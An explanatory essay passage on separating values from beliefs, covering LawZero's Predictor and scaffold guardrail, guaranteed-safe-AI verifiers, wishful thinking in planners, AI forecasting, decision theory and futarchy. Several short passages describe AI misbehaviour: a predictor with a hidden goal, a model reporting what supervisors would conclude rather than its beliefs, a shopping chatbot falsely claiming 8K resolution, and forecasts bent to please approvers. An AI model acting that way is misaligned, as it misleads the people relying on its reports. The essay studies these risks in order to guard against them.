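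The original proposal had two parts, a *world model* that generates theories to explain the data and an *inference machine* that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version built around a single component called the Predictor.

First, software would sort the training data into facts, such as verified measurements and mathematical proofs, and records of what people have said. If a transport minister writes that a new route is safe, the dataset records only that the minister wrote this. The Predictor then has to use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the route is safe. An ordinary language model learns from the same sentence how likely people are to write such things, rather than how likely they are to be right.

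Moral claims get the same treatment, so "Torture is wrong" enters the dataset as a statement by a particular person. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without being motivated to follow that principle. Any values in the finished system therefore have to come from outside the Predictor.

The developers then train the Predictor to fit this fixed dataset, and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. It also restricts the developers, who may not, for example, compare several versions of the Predictor in use and keep the one that led to the results they liked best.

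At the last stage, a program called the scaffold decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero gives the example of a user who wants to know whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The same check could screen the actions of a different AI system.

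The designers supply the values here by listing which outcomes count as harmful and setting the limit. The way the scaffold measures risk is also a value judgment, though it looks technical. The scaffold compares the two probabilities in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. With a limit of 0.5, the scaffold would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 100 times as much expected harm. There may be good reasons to guard small risks this strictly, but they don't come from skill at forecasting.

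Some rules are too vague to spell out as a list of harms. For these, the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues has the AI generate plausible interpretations of the rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. A rule against "unreasonable danger to passengers" might mean no extra deaths, or no extra injuries of any kind. One strict interpretation can therefore block a plan that most passengers would accept. The procedure also moves part of value specification back into belief estimation, because the AI has to estimate what people meant by the rule.

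A guardrail can only rule options out. If both bus plans pass the safety check, the council still needs its 100-hour figure to compare them.

#### Could a pure predictor still be dangerous?

A system trained only to predict might still acquire goals by accident. According to the 2025 proposal, this is unlikely, partly because a theory of the world that also encodes a hidden goal takes longer to write down. Under the proposed design, each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate goal would presumably need many more.

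The 2026 paper puts the argument in the form of an inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is an upper limit on the fraction of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, based on the random starting point of training. C is the most that training could multiply this fraction by. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such Predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be no higher than 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards this.

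These are reasonable arguments, but the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones until there is a Predictor to study. The procedure for sorting facts from claims doesn't exist yet either. The paper states what the procedure must achieve but gives no algorithm.

Friedl (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that depends only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect. This is because an AI that reports its beliefs and one that reports whatever its supervisors would conclude can give the same answers wherever the supervisors are able to check. The theorem doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who claim only that the probability of danger is low. They also require more than good answers from their Predictor, which has to support its conclusions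 with written statements whose probabilities are consistent with one another. They acknowledge that beliefs the system can't put into words could still escape this check.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists other safety concerns that the argument doesn't cover: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The last matters most for objective design. An AI that runs a city's buses is an agent, so showing that its forecasting component is safe would be only part of the case for trusting it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

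### A written specification and a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification according to the world model.

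In the bus example, the council might specify that the probability of more than 4 injuries in any week must stay below 1%. Engineers would build a model of traffic, drivers and weather that estimates the probability of each number of injuries under any timetable. A planning AI would search for a timetable and submit it with a proof that it meets the council's limit. If the proof had a gap, the verifier would reject the timetable.

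The planning AI could be untrustworthy without doing much damage, because the verifier can be a short program that people understand completely. Buterin's argument for markets has a similar basis, since counting injuries is easier than forecasting them, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. But the verifier gives its answer before any buses run, while the city learns that a market's forecast was wrong only after people have been hurt.

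The weakness of this design is that the proof applies only to the world model. If the engineers left out a dangerous junction that the bus driver knows about, the verifier will still accept a valid proof, even though the model doesn't match the real city. The design therefore needs an excellent world model, and there is disagreement about what to build it from. *AI and World Models* (2026) criticises Scientist AI for relying on neural networks, even in the short term, because nobody has a workable theory of what such a network contains or can prove general results about it. The paper instead proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices along with proofs of their safety, which non-AI methods would check. It would also need a "Common Ground", an understanding shared with the user that lets them discuss what the device is supposed to do. The criticism of neural networks seems fair if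 the aim is proof. But they are the only models so far that cover close to the range of situations a city bus meets, and a hand-written model that people can reason about may have to leave most of these out.

Writing the specification is hard as well. It is easy to express an injury limit mathematically, but hard to express a requirement that the routes treat every neighbourhood fairly. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case, so their guardrail works with several interpretations of a rule. Like that guardrail, a specification of this kind only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

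Most of the work since 2024 has been on the components. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop them. Other researchers have worked on what the objective should be. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) keep the separate world model but drop the proof, and replace the pass-or-fail specification with a measure of human power that the AI should increase. Human power here means people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

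The formula measures a person's power in bits. Ignoring delays, someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4) = 2 bits. If each goal would succeed only half the time, their power falls to log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0, because the formula squares each probability at its suggested setting. The rule for combining people's power favours equality, so two people with 2 bits each count for more than one with 3 bits and one with 1.

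The AI in this design needs only a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and it works without knowing or estimating what anyone actually wants. This avoids the problem of inferring values from choices, which Manski illustrated with his imaginary proposers. But the designers still make large value judgments, such as how much to prefer reliable options and how strongly to oppose inequality. Heitzig and Potham derive parts of the formula from stated principles, so a critic can at least see which principle to reject. Their work is theoretical, and they leave tests of the approach to a companion paper.

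### What today's assistants do instead

Current AI assistants have no comparable division. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes how developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to improve its reasoning and teach it to complete tasks with software tools. This stage also includes RLHF, in which human raters, or AI systems trained to predict their ratings, score the model's outputs. Some developers also train the model on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

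The first stage mainly produces something like beliefs about what people write. The later stages mostly shape how the model behaves. All the stages adjust the same network, and nobody can identify which part contains the forecasts and which contains the goals. Training meant to make the model more agreeable may therefore also change what it says about the world. In a small example of this, the shopping chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

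Written principles make the intended values easier to inspect, because anyone can read the document and object to a sentence in it. But the trained network determines the model's actions. Training uses the document to adjust that network, and the result may differ from what was intended.

A shared network has advantages, though. A user who asks for "a safe route home" relies on both the assistant's knowledge of streets and its sense of what the user would consider safe. Specifying the latter in numbers would be tedious, and the split designs all require people to do that kind of work in advance. Developers could also build a partial split from existing models. For example, a city could ask an assistant only for the probabilities and use ordinary software to apply the council's 100-hour figure.

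This would work only if the probabilities were coherent. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain, a 20% chance of an accident if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. These imply an accident probability of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13%. If the model gives 20% when someone asks about accidents directly, the city's decision could depend on how an official phrased the question. LawZero's training method would penalise such inconsistencies.

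*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models are already consistent. The models had to judge, for example, whether a claim was true given several sources' track records. They answered the direct question and its parts in separate conversations so that they couldn't make the numbers match. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Averaging repeated answers would not remove these inconsistencies.

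A city could use the size of the inconsistency to flag doubtful forecasts before it knows the outcome, because in every model the least consistent answers had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as the most consistent ones.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models violate Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answers over ten pieces of evidence. The best assistants may therefore be consistent enough to serve as forecasters. But even a perfectly consistent forecaster can assign too much probability to good news, so consistency doesn't rule out bias from approval training.

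### Wishful thinking

A planning AI can develop a more direct kind of bias if its world model learns from the wrong signal. Suppose a developer can't wait a year for injury counts, so they train the whole system on the score it *predicts* for its chosen plan. The score is the number of hours saved minus 100 for each expected injury. Plan A saves 900 hours, so if the world model correctly forecasts 5 injuries, the predicted score is 400.

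Training will now favour any change that raises this number. A better bus plan would raise it but is hard to find. Adjusting the world model to forecast fewer injuries would also raise it, to 600 for 3 injuries or 900 for none, without making the buses any safer. This is *wishful thinking*, in which the system's goals distort its predictions. A milder version could arise when people rate the plans, because a plan with a reassuring forecast is easier to approve.

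Developers can fix this by training the world model on accuracy alone. In the example, they would adjust it only to reduce the gap between its forecasts and recorded injuries. If the true number is 5 and the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 3 gets a penalty of 4, a forecast of 0 gets a penalty of 25, and a forecast of 5 gets no penalty. The part that chooses plans would still learn to raise the score, but it could not change the forecasts.

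LawZero's consequence-invariant training is a strict version of this remedy. Its rule about choosing between versions of a model shows why the strictness might be necessary. Suppose a company trains ten world models on accuracy alone, then keeps whichever one leads the council to approve the most plans. The council tends to approve plans with low injury forecasts, so the company has selected for optimistic forecasts even though no individual model learned to be optimistic.

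A world model has limited capacity, so somebody must decide whether it should predict injuries more accurately than the colour of buses. Aiming for accuracy doesn't settle that choice, which properly depends on values. People's goals can determine how much of the model's capacity goes to each question, as long as they don't influence the answers.

A planner can also go wrong when its world model is unbiased. If it picks the timetable with the best forecast out of a thousand, it will tend to pick one whose forecast happens to be too favourable. This may partly explain why the five projects that won Optimism's grants fell so far short of their forecasts. The city could ask a second, independent forecaster to assess the winning timetable before adopting it. If a published forecast can change the outcome, even a forecaster trained on accuracy might gain by making its own prediction come true.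 This is why LawZero's training excludes any feedback from the Predictor's effects on the world.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

By mid-2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, both on ForecastBench and in the tournament that Wilson described. Some were also making money. Alexander reports that the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months, doubling its money about every two weeks. FutureSearch's system was beating the stock market by 25%, using a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market went up or down. Profits show that an AI's forecasts were more accurate than other traders' on the questions where it chose to bet. A tournament makes every entrant answer the same questions, including those where they have no special insight, so its scores are closer to the evidence a city would need.

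Several Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently begun a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. Nobody will know the outcome for years, but the similarity of the three forecasts is reassuring.

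However, a donor deciding whether to support the project needs to know how much it would change that chance, which Optimism's grants contest also left out. If colds would have a 6.9% chance of halving anyway, perhaps because other laboratories are working on the same vaccines, the project adds almost nothing. A tournament would give the 7% forecast the same score whether the project added 0.1 percentage points or all 7.

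Nearly all the evidence on AI forecasting has this limit, because most questions in tournaments and markets are about what will happen, not what an action would change. Skill at predicting events probably helps with predicting the effects of actions, since both require knowledge of how the world works. But a forecaster can predict events well by spotting patterns, such as which kinds of project tend to succeed, without knowing what would change if someone intervened.

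Potash's study includes one direct test of reasoning about interventions. The models received a table of counts and had to give the probability of an outcome if someone *imposed* a treatment rather than just observed it. In one example, the table covered batteries, and the models had to adjust for each battery's production line. Their answers were almost always consistent with their own adjustments. But the comparison between models included only five such problems, and each table already contained the one factor that needed adjusting for, which is often the hardest thing to find in a real decision.

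Randomised trials would be a better test because they measure effects directly. A city with 40 bus routes could draw lots to decide which 20 switch to a new timetable. Before the switch, it could ask several AI systems to predict the difference in injuries between those routes and the other 20 over the next year. It could then grade the predictions like any other forecast.

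## Can values and beliefs be separated at all?

Futarchy, LawZero's Predictor and the other split designs all take values from one source and beliefs from another. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers of science have found reasons to doubt that the two can be separated, but they mean different things by separation. Some have tried to distinguish the values and beliefs behind one person's choices, and others have tried to combine those of a group. Still others question whether anyone can keep values out of a scientific estimate, or beliefs out of a statement of goals.

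### Reading beliefs from choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how someone's choices might reveal both what they believe and what they want. If someone would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, they presumably think heads is more likely. Savage extended this idea to choices between *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone whose preferences obey Savage's axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem also gives that person exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function (apart from the arbitrary zero point and unit), which seems to prove that values and beliefs can be separated.

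The result depends on a prize being worth the same whatever happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

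Suppose Mr Smith believes the operation has an 80% chance of failing, and money would be worth a quarter as much to him if his wife died. A bet that pays a dollar if the operation fails is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to him, and one that pays a dollar if it succeeds is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. He is indifferent between the bets, so the decision theorist wrongly concludes that he puts the chances at 50-50. Mrs Smith might rely on that estimate and agree to an operation that her husband thinks she probably won't survive.

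Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that an alternative reading of this kind is always available. Let P(s) be the probability that Savage's method gives to a state s, and let Q(s) be any other probability above zero. For every outcome x,

P(s) × U(x) = Q(s) × [P(s) / Q(s)] × U(x)

The term in square brackets rescales the utilities in each state, and this exactly cancels the change in the probabilities. If the method gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the same choices also fit probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with the utilities multiplied by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 in one state and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 in the other. Here is an act that the original reading values at 10 if the operation fails and 4 if it succeeds:

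| Reading of the choices | If the operation fails | If it succeeds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, original utilities | 0.5 × 10 | 0.5 × 4 | 7 |
| 80% chance of failure, rescaled utilities | 0.8 × 6.25 | 0.2 × 10 | 7 |

The totals match for every act, so no choice could show which reading is correct. We can even rescale any expert's utilities so that the expert appears to think every state equally likely.

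Some misleading bets violate Savage's axioms. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but he would become more cautious as a widower, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. Suppose he can choose between $100 if the operation fails and $100 if it succeeds and he also wins a one-in-five draw. The first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he switches to the first bet. A decision theorist would notice that these choices are inconsistent. But if grief reduces the value of every prize by the same factor, Mr Smith's bets are consistent even though they misrepresent his beliefs.

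Describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$100 as a widower" and "$100 with a living wife" count as different, would fix this but create another problem. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that gives Mr Smith "$100 as a widower" if his wife survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. It is hard to see what a preference about such an impossible act could reveal.

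The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids these impossible acts. In this theory, people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "bus drivers will strike next week", and an act is just a proposition that someone can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

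This fits real decisions better, but it leaves beliefs even less settled. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that don't even agree on which propositions are more likely. For example, Anna and Ben might have these attitudes to a strike:

| Person | Chance of a strike | Desirability of a strike | Chance of no strike | Desirability of no strike |
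|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | −6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Ben's probability for each proposition is Anna's multiplied by 1 + D/3, where D is the desirability Anna gives it, and Ben's desirability is D divided by the same amount. If this rule also holds for every more detailed possibility, and Anna rates them all above −3, the two will rank all propositions in the same order. They would therefore make the same choices, even though Anna expects a strike and Ben doesn't.

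Some philosophers don't find this troubling. James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right here, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine someone's beliefs. Joyce would add people's direct judgments about which events are more likely. Richard Bradley gets a unique set of probabilities by also including preferences about "if" statements. Baccelli similarly concludes that a complete solution needs evidence beyond choices, but later argued that the problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility.

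These replies favour the split, because a designer who collects forecasts directly doesn't need to extract them from choices. But futarchy collects forecasts through bets, which are themselves choices. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance of a recession, and expects a dollar to be worth twice as much to them in one. They would pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a recession, because at that price their expected gain (0.2 × 2 × 67 cents) is about the same as their expected loss (0.8 × 33 cents). If most traders valued money this way, the price would be higher than the probability they assign to a recession. This could distort bets on GDP, though probably not bets on a bus route, which has little effect on most traders' wealth.

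A forecaster who earns points for accuracy is also placing a kind of bet, and Mr Smith might care as little about points as about dollars if his wife died. An AI forecaster may have an advantage here, because an AI trained only on its score has no marriage or savings to make a point worth more in one state than in another.

### Combining the views of a group

A city's residents have different values and beliefs. A natural way to combine them is to average everyone's utilities, average everyone's probabilities, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

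Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a procedure for combining the beliefs and values of a group's members can meet three modest requirements only if it takes the group's beliefs from a single member, who acts as a dictator on questions of fact. The first requirement is that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The second is that the group adopts any belief that all its members share. The third is the *Pareto principle*, which forbids the group to choose one option when every member prefers another.

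*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a related theorem that Mongin proved in 1995 for people who obey Savage's axioms. Under a weak form of the Pareto principle, one person has to dictate either the group's probabilities or its utilities, and under a strong form no procedure works.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to explain the conflict. Two gentlemen can either fight to the death or go home. Each values victory at +1, defeat at −5 and going home at 0. Suppose each is 90% sure that he will win:

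| Whose figures | If man 1 wins | If man 2 wins | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.1 × (−5) | +0.4 |
| Man 2 | 0.1 × (−5) | 0.9 × 1 | +0.4 |
| Averages of both | 0.5 × (−2) | 0.5 × (−2) | −2 |

Both men want to fight, so the Pareto principle favours the duel. But the average of their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, and either result has an average value of −2. A group that averages values and beliefs separately would therefore reject the duel.

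Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) think it can be right to override two people who agree, as in the duel, where the men agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Each man gains from the duel only if his chance of winning is more than 5 in 6, so no single estimate could make it a good idea for both. Their paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turns this into a general test, which gives weight to a unanimous preference only if some shared set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. People can trade because their tastes differ without anyone being wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be.

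Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, and gives a political example. A poor country with an old way of life could build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Half the people, say, want the bridge because they expect it to sweep the old ways aside, while the rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to the old ways. Whichever forecast is right, half of them will regret building it. Mongin argues that an international funder shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

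If the Pareto principle applies only when people agree on the probabilities, the impossibility disappears. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group respects this restricted principle exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. Separate averaging is then more than just permissible, since no other way of combining the members' views will do. (The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it still allows one person to have all of them.)

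This seems a good reason to accept the override in public decisions, where people are choosing for each other and a forecast can show that some of them are mistaken. It is a weaker reason to stop two adults from risking their own lives, and Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel should be forbidden. Separating values from forecasts can also make political compromise harder, since people can often compromise on a policy because they don't have to agree about why it is good. A government that asked for the two separately would bring the disagreement into the open, and might lose a policy that everyone was willing to support.

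Averaging can also fail because it ignores the private information behind people's probabilities. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Both answer 10%, so the average is 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so both must have drawn white, and the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection to the restricted Pareto principle, since two people may agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's information.

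Mongin proposes letting the two people hear each other's estimates, after which they would both work out what had happened. A betting market similarly lets traders see the price and revise their beliefs before they bet again. A poll that collects everyone's forecast once and averages them gives people no chance to revise.

Simple averaging also goes wrong when new evidence arrives, because the group's forecast then depends on whether the forecasters average before or after they update, and it shouldn't. Suppose one forecaster gives a bridge project an 80% chance of finishing on time and another gives it 20%. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the project will finish on time as if it won't. If they average first, they start from 50% and end at 80%. If each updates first, they reach 94% and 50%, which average to 72%.

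*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows how to avoid this by averaging values in the ordinary way but combining beliefs geometrically. In this example, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the two forecasters' odds. The forecasters start at 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the group starts at even odds, and the evidence moves it to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the forecasters update before their beliefs are combined, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, which also combine to 4 to 1. The method uses different formulas for values and beliefs, so it relies on separating the two.

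A group can sometimes make a decision without agreeing on a forecast. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on Danan and colleagues' 2016 principle that a group should respect a unanimous preference when its members have the same tastes but different beliefs. Suppose all the councillors agree that preventing an injury is worth 100 hours, but expect plan A to cause 2, 3 or 3.5 injuries a week. Plan A scores 700, 600 or 550, depending on the forecast, and plan B scores 500, so they can all support plan A.

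### Value judgments in scientific estimates

These theorems start from individual beliefs, which they assume contain no values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even scientists' beliefs contain values. He said that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

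The expected-utility rule shows how values affect the required level of evidence. Suppose an engineer has to accept or reject the hypothesis that a new type of bus brake is safe. The engineer should accept it if its probability is higher than

cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If approving an unsafe brake is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the engineer should call a brake safe when the probability that it is safe exceeds 50%. If approving an unsafe brake is 99 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99%. An engineer who tells the council only that the brake is "safe" has already applied some threshold, and the council may not know what it was.

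Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the brake has a 97% chance of being safe and let other people decide what to do. This is also the forecaster's job in a split design. Jeffrey also pointed out that a single hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and the harm from a mistake may be different in each. A 97% chance might be enough for a trial on an empty track but far too low for a school bus, so no single threshold would suit everyone who uses the result.

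Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 97%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is strong enough. But being 97% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's own confidence. A gambler, for example, can have some degree of confidence that a horse will win without first investigating what that degree is.

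Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Before scientists report a probability, they have to decide what to count as evidence. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and reached different conclusions about which ones showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide benign risks understating a danger to the public, while calling it malignant risks burdening industry with needless rules. Any probability that scientists calculate from the slides depends on these decisions, but readers can't see them in the final number.

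Jeffrey's defenders could extend the same solution to the slides. If 40 slides clearly show cancer and another 20 each have a 50% chance of showing it, a pathologist who wants to avoid false alarms would count 40, and one who wants to avoid missing a cancer would count 60. A pathologist who recorded the uncertainty would report an expected count of 50 and a range around it, without deciding which mistake was worse. This would be tedious for a person, but an AI system could carry thousands of such probabilities through to the final estimate.

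But even an AI would have to stop somewhere. Someone has to decide which tissue to examine, how closely to look, and which statistical models to consider. Douglas therefore seems right that no estimate is completely free of value judgments, although careful reporting can greatly reduce their influence.

Some of these judgments are in the wrong place and easy to move. Suppose a clerk records bus injuries and has to decide whether a passenger with a sore neck counts as injured. An AI forecaster that learns from these records will predict what the clerk would write down. But whether a sore neck matters is a question about values, so the council should answer it when it defines an injury. The clerk then only has to find out whether the passenger's neck hurts.

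In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but must never replace evidence, a distinction that forecasters could also follow. A pathologist worried about public health can ask for a second opinion before calling a slide benign, but can't call it malignant out of dislike for chemical companies. The same rule applies when people's goals decide how much of a world model's capacity goes to each question. LawZero's design also follows Jeffrey's advice, because the risk limit is outside the Predictor.

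### Beliefs inside a statement of goals

Values can affect forecasts, and beliefs can also become part of the goals. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, listed futarchy among their disagreements. He doubted that values and beliefs can "be so easily separated" and thought futarchy could work only on a very partial basis. He also suspected Hanson of seeking false precision by trying to reduce every meaningful claim to basic facts.

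Cowen doesn't develop the point about separation, but support for it is easy to find. Most of the things people would put in a welfare metric are partly means to something else. People value GDP mostly because they believe that higher incomes make lives better, and a metric based on GDP contains that belief. Optimism's metric contained the belief that deposits are a sign of a useful project, and Geodesic's contained the belief that good research attracts citations.

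A belief inside the metric can do harm because forecasters cannot correct it. Suppose the council counts each injury as a loss of 100 hours and also subtracts 10 hours for each case of speeding by a bus, because it believes that speeding causes injuries. If ten cases of speeding lead to one injury on average, the metric subtracts 100 hours for the injury and another 100 for the speeding, which is twice what the council intended. If researchers later find that speeding on these roads causes no injuries, the metric will still subtract 10 hours for each case, and even perfect forecasts will steer the city towards slower buses that prevent no injuries.

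The council could solve this by removing speeding from the metric and letting the forecasters work out its effects. To decide what belongs in the metric, the council can ask whether people would still care about something if it had none of its expected effects. Residents might still care about privacy, for example, but not about the number of police on the streets. Applying this test strictly would leave a metric full of things that are slow or difficult to measure, such as how well people's lives go. Councils will therefore have to use some proxies, but they can at least write down the belief behind each one so that someone can check it later.

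People also learn what they value by seeing what their stated values lead to. A councillor might agree to 100 hours per injury in the abstract, then change their mind on hearing that it favours plan A, with its two extra injuries a week. Values and beliefs can still be separated. The forecasters could tell the council in advance that any figure above 150 hours leads to plan B, and the council could set its figure with that in mind. Councillors might pick the figure that gives them the plan they already wanted, but they would have to defend that figure in public and use it again for the next plan.

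Cowen also objects that voting lets people express themselves and helps maintain public morale and cohesion, which may matter more than finding the best policy. Futarchy would keep elections, so voters could still express their values, but they might enjoy it less. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that good decisions require people to spend over 90% of their attention on facts, whereas people who want to feel righteous and bond with their allies do best with a more even mix of facts and values. He argues that these people use factual claims to make crushing the other side look fair, so they resist any method of estimating facts that they can't adjust. Hanson offers no data for these percentages, but if his explanation is right, the main obstacle to separating facts and values in politics is that many people don't want to. Even Hanson claims only that politics could "largely (if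 not entirely)" separate them.

Politicians have a more direct motive for mixing values and beliefs. Hanson worries that legislators could get any policy they wanted by writing it into the definition of welfare. To get a particular road, they could add a term that is large if the government builds the road and zero otherwise. Traders would then have to agree that the road would raise welfare.

In the bus example, suppose the council adds 1,000 points to the metric if the city runs plan B. Plan B's score rises from 500 to 1,500, against 600 for plan A. The forecast for plan B would have to rise from 1 injury a week to more than 10 before plan A scored higher. The market's forecasts might be excellent, but they would have almost no influence on the decision.

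Hanson suggests that courts could strike down such rigged definitions, much as they enforce the rule that a tax law can't too directly single out one person. This would probably work against a term that names a road. It would be harder to apply to a term that rewards "rapid transport links between the capital and the coast", if only one proposed road fits the description. Courts also couldn't ban all terms that refer to government actions, because Hanson wants the metric to allow actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A penalty for torture, for example, is a legitimate value even though it rules out a policy. Judges would have to ask whether legislators object to the act itself or are protecting a favourite project, and legislators can easily misstate their reasons.

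If the courts fail, Hanson would rely on voters to treat rigged definitions as a scandal. In the worst case, legislators would choose policies directly, returning the country to something like ordinary democracy. This would limit the damage a rigged metric could do to a government, but an AI system's owner might write a preferred action into the objective without any courts or voters to object.

The same problem can occur in reverse if a market changes the values. Hanson gives the example of a treaty in which two countries agree to count each other's welfare as part of their own. Traders might approve it because it would raise the official figure, even if nobody's life improved. Hanson would let the market decide on the treaty's practical terms and elected representatives decide whether to change the metric.

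Hanson's paper also mentions a version of futarchy, credited to Peter McCluskey, in which representatives choose a range of hypothetical comparisons between national outcomes instead of writing a welfare formula. A jury or the legislature later judges a random sample of these comparisons. Anyone can propose a formula, and the official one is whichever traders expect to match those judgments most often. This is close to Buterin's distilled human judgement. A single rigged term would be harder to insert because the formula would have to predict a jury's opinions on many cases. But traders would be forecasting values as well as facts, and people would keep only the power to judge the sample.

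### What kind of separation is left

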